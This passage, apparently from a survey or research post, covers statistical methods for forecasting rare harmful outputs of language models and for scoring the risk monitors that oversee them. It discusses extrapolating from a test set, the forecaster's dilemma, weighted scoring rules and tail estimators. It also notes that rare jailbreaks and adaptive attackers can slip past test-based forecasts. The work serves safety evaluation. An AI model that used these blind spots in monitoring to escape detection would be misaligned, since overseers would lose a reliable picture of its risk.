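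*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on samples. The paper suggests that such methods could eventually greatly reduce the compute needed to train on losses dominated by rare events. So far, they work for simple networks with random weights, not for trained language models.

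### Forecasts beyond the test set

A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces a certain harmful behavior, and extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest values. They convert each probability to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, for high scores,

$$P(\psi > x) \approx C e^{-ax}.$$

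Under this assumption, $-\log p$ for the worst query shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-6}$. Then $-\log_{10} p$ has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is $10^{-4.5}$, and for the worst of a million it is about 0.3%.

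In tests on Claude models, 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but excludes other ways of giving the same information. The largest deployments in the study were only about a thousand times the size of the test set.

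The main risk is the assumption about the tail. It means that $1/(-\log p)$, whose logarithm is $\psi$, has a power-law tail with exponent $a$. That exponent is a max-functional, so no score elicits it, and a few untested queries can determine its value. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries misses it 99% of the time, and the forecast is then the same as if the jailbreak did not exist. A deployment with a million queries would include about ten that contain the jailbreak.

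*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* combines its own estimates with the same branch of statistics and predicts the worst probability among unseen queries well. But its test and deployment sets were, roughly, a random 30% and 70% of the same collection of paraphrases, so most unseen queries were rewordings of requests already in the test set. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that attackers who adapt to a model would violate.

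### Why scoring only disasters rewards exaggeration

It is a mistake to rank monitors by whether they warned of an accident that happened. Suppose one monitor correctly reports a harm rate of one in a million and another always reports 50%. When harm occurs, their log losses are 13.8 and 0.69, so the second looks much better. Over all runs, however, its average loss is about 47,000 times as high as the first's.

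*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues, describes this problem in economic and weather forecasting. If evaluators look only at cases in which a disaster happened, the best strategy is to always predict one. With log loss, for example, predicting a disaster with probability $r$ gives a loss of $-\log r$ in each of these cases, which is lowest at $r = 1$.

Examining only the runs that ended in disaster also makes a calibrated monitor look bad. If the monitor reports a 10% risk of harm for each of 1,000 runs, about 100 of them will cause harm. An investigator who examines only those 100 will find that the monitor gave each one a low probability of harm. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping runs by the risk the monitor reported instead, as an ordinary calibration check does.

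### What weighted scores repair

An evaluator may still want to concentrate on severe outcomes. The solution is to score the probability of a severe outcome on every run, and its severity only when one occurs. Let $u$ be a cost threshold, $r$ the reported probability of exceeding it, and $g$ the reported distribution of costs above it. The score is

$$S = \begin{cases} -\log(1-r) & \text{if } y \le u,\\ -\log r - \log g(y) & \text{if } y > u. \end{cases}$$

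The terms in $r$ are ordinary log loss, so exaggerating the risk no longer lowers the expected loss. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) divides the problem in this way. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) credits Holzmann and Klar with showing that adding a proper score for the event itself corrects a score that is otherwise insensitive to how often severe outcomes occur.

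*Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by *censoring*, which replaces all ordinary outcomes with a single point before scoring. The score then depends on how often ordinary outcomes occur, but not on the differences among them. For the toy agent with a threshold of 5, censoring would merge A and B and leave C and D unchanged.

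*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a similar fix for single-number forecasts. For example, a Bregman score whose function $\phi$ is flat below a threshold and curves upward above it gives no penalty when the forecast and the outcome are both below the threshold, but still no forecast has a lower expected score than the true mean.

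The far tail is still hard to evaluate. Lerch and colleagues found that any advantage of weighted scores disappears as the threshold becomes more extreme. Brehmer and Strokorb's result also still holds for a fixed threshold, so a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well as the true distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens their result by showing that using several proper scores at once does not help.

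Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, get further by raising the threshold as the dataset grows. They take the $k$ largest of $n$ costs, divide each by the next largest cost after them, and score forecasts of these ratios. If the probability of a cost above $x$ shrinks like $x^{-a}$, the ratios $z_1, \dots, z_k$ approximately follow a distribution with density $a z^{-a-1}$. The average log loss is then

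$$-\log a + (a+1)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log z_i,$$

which is lowest when $1/a$ equals the average of $\log z_i$. This is a standard estimate of tail heaviness, named after Bruce Hill. For ratios of 1.2, 2 and 5, it gives $a \approx 1.2$.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that the estimate converges to the true value as $n$ grows, provided that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$ and the tail follows a power law. The method does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because it does not apply one fixed score to single outcomes. But it can't detect a heavier tail that has not yet appeared among the largest costs. In a thousand runs of the toy agent, the five largest costs are usually all 10. All the ratios are then 1, and the estimated tail is so thin that it assigns no probability to a deleted database.
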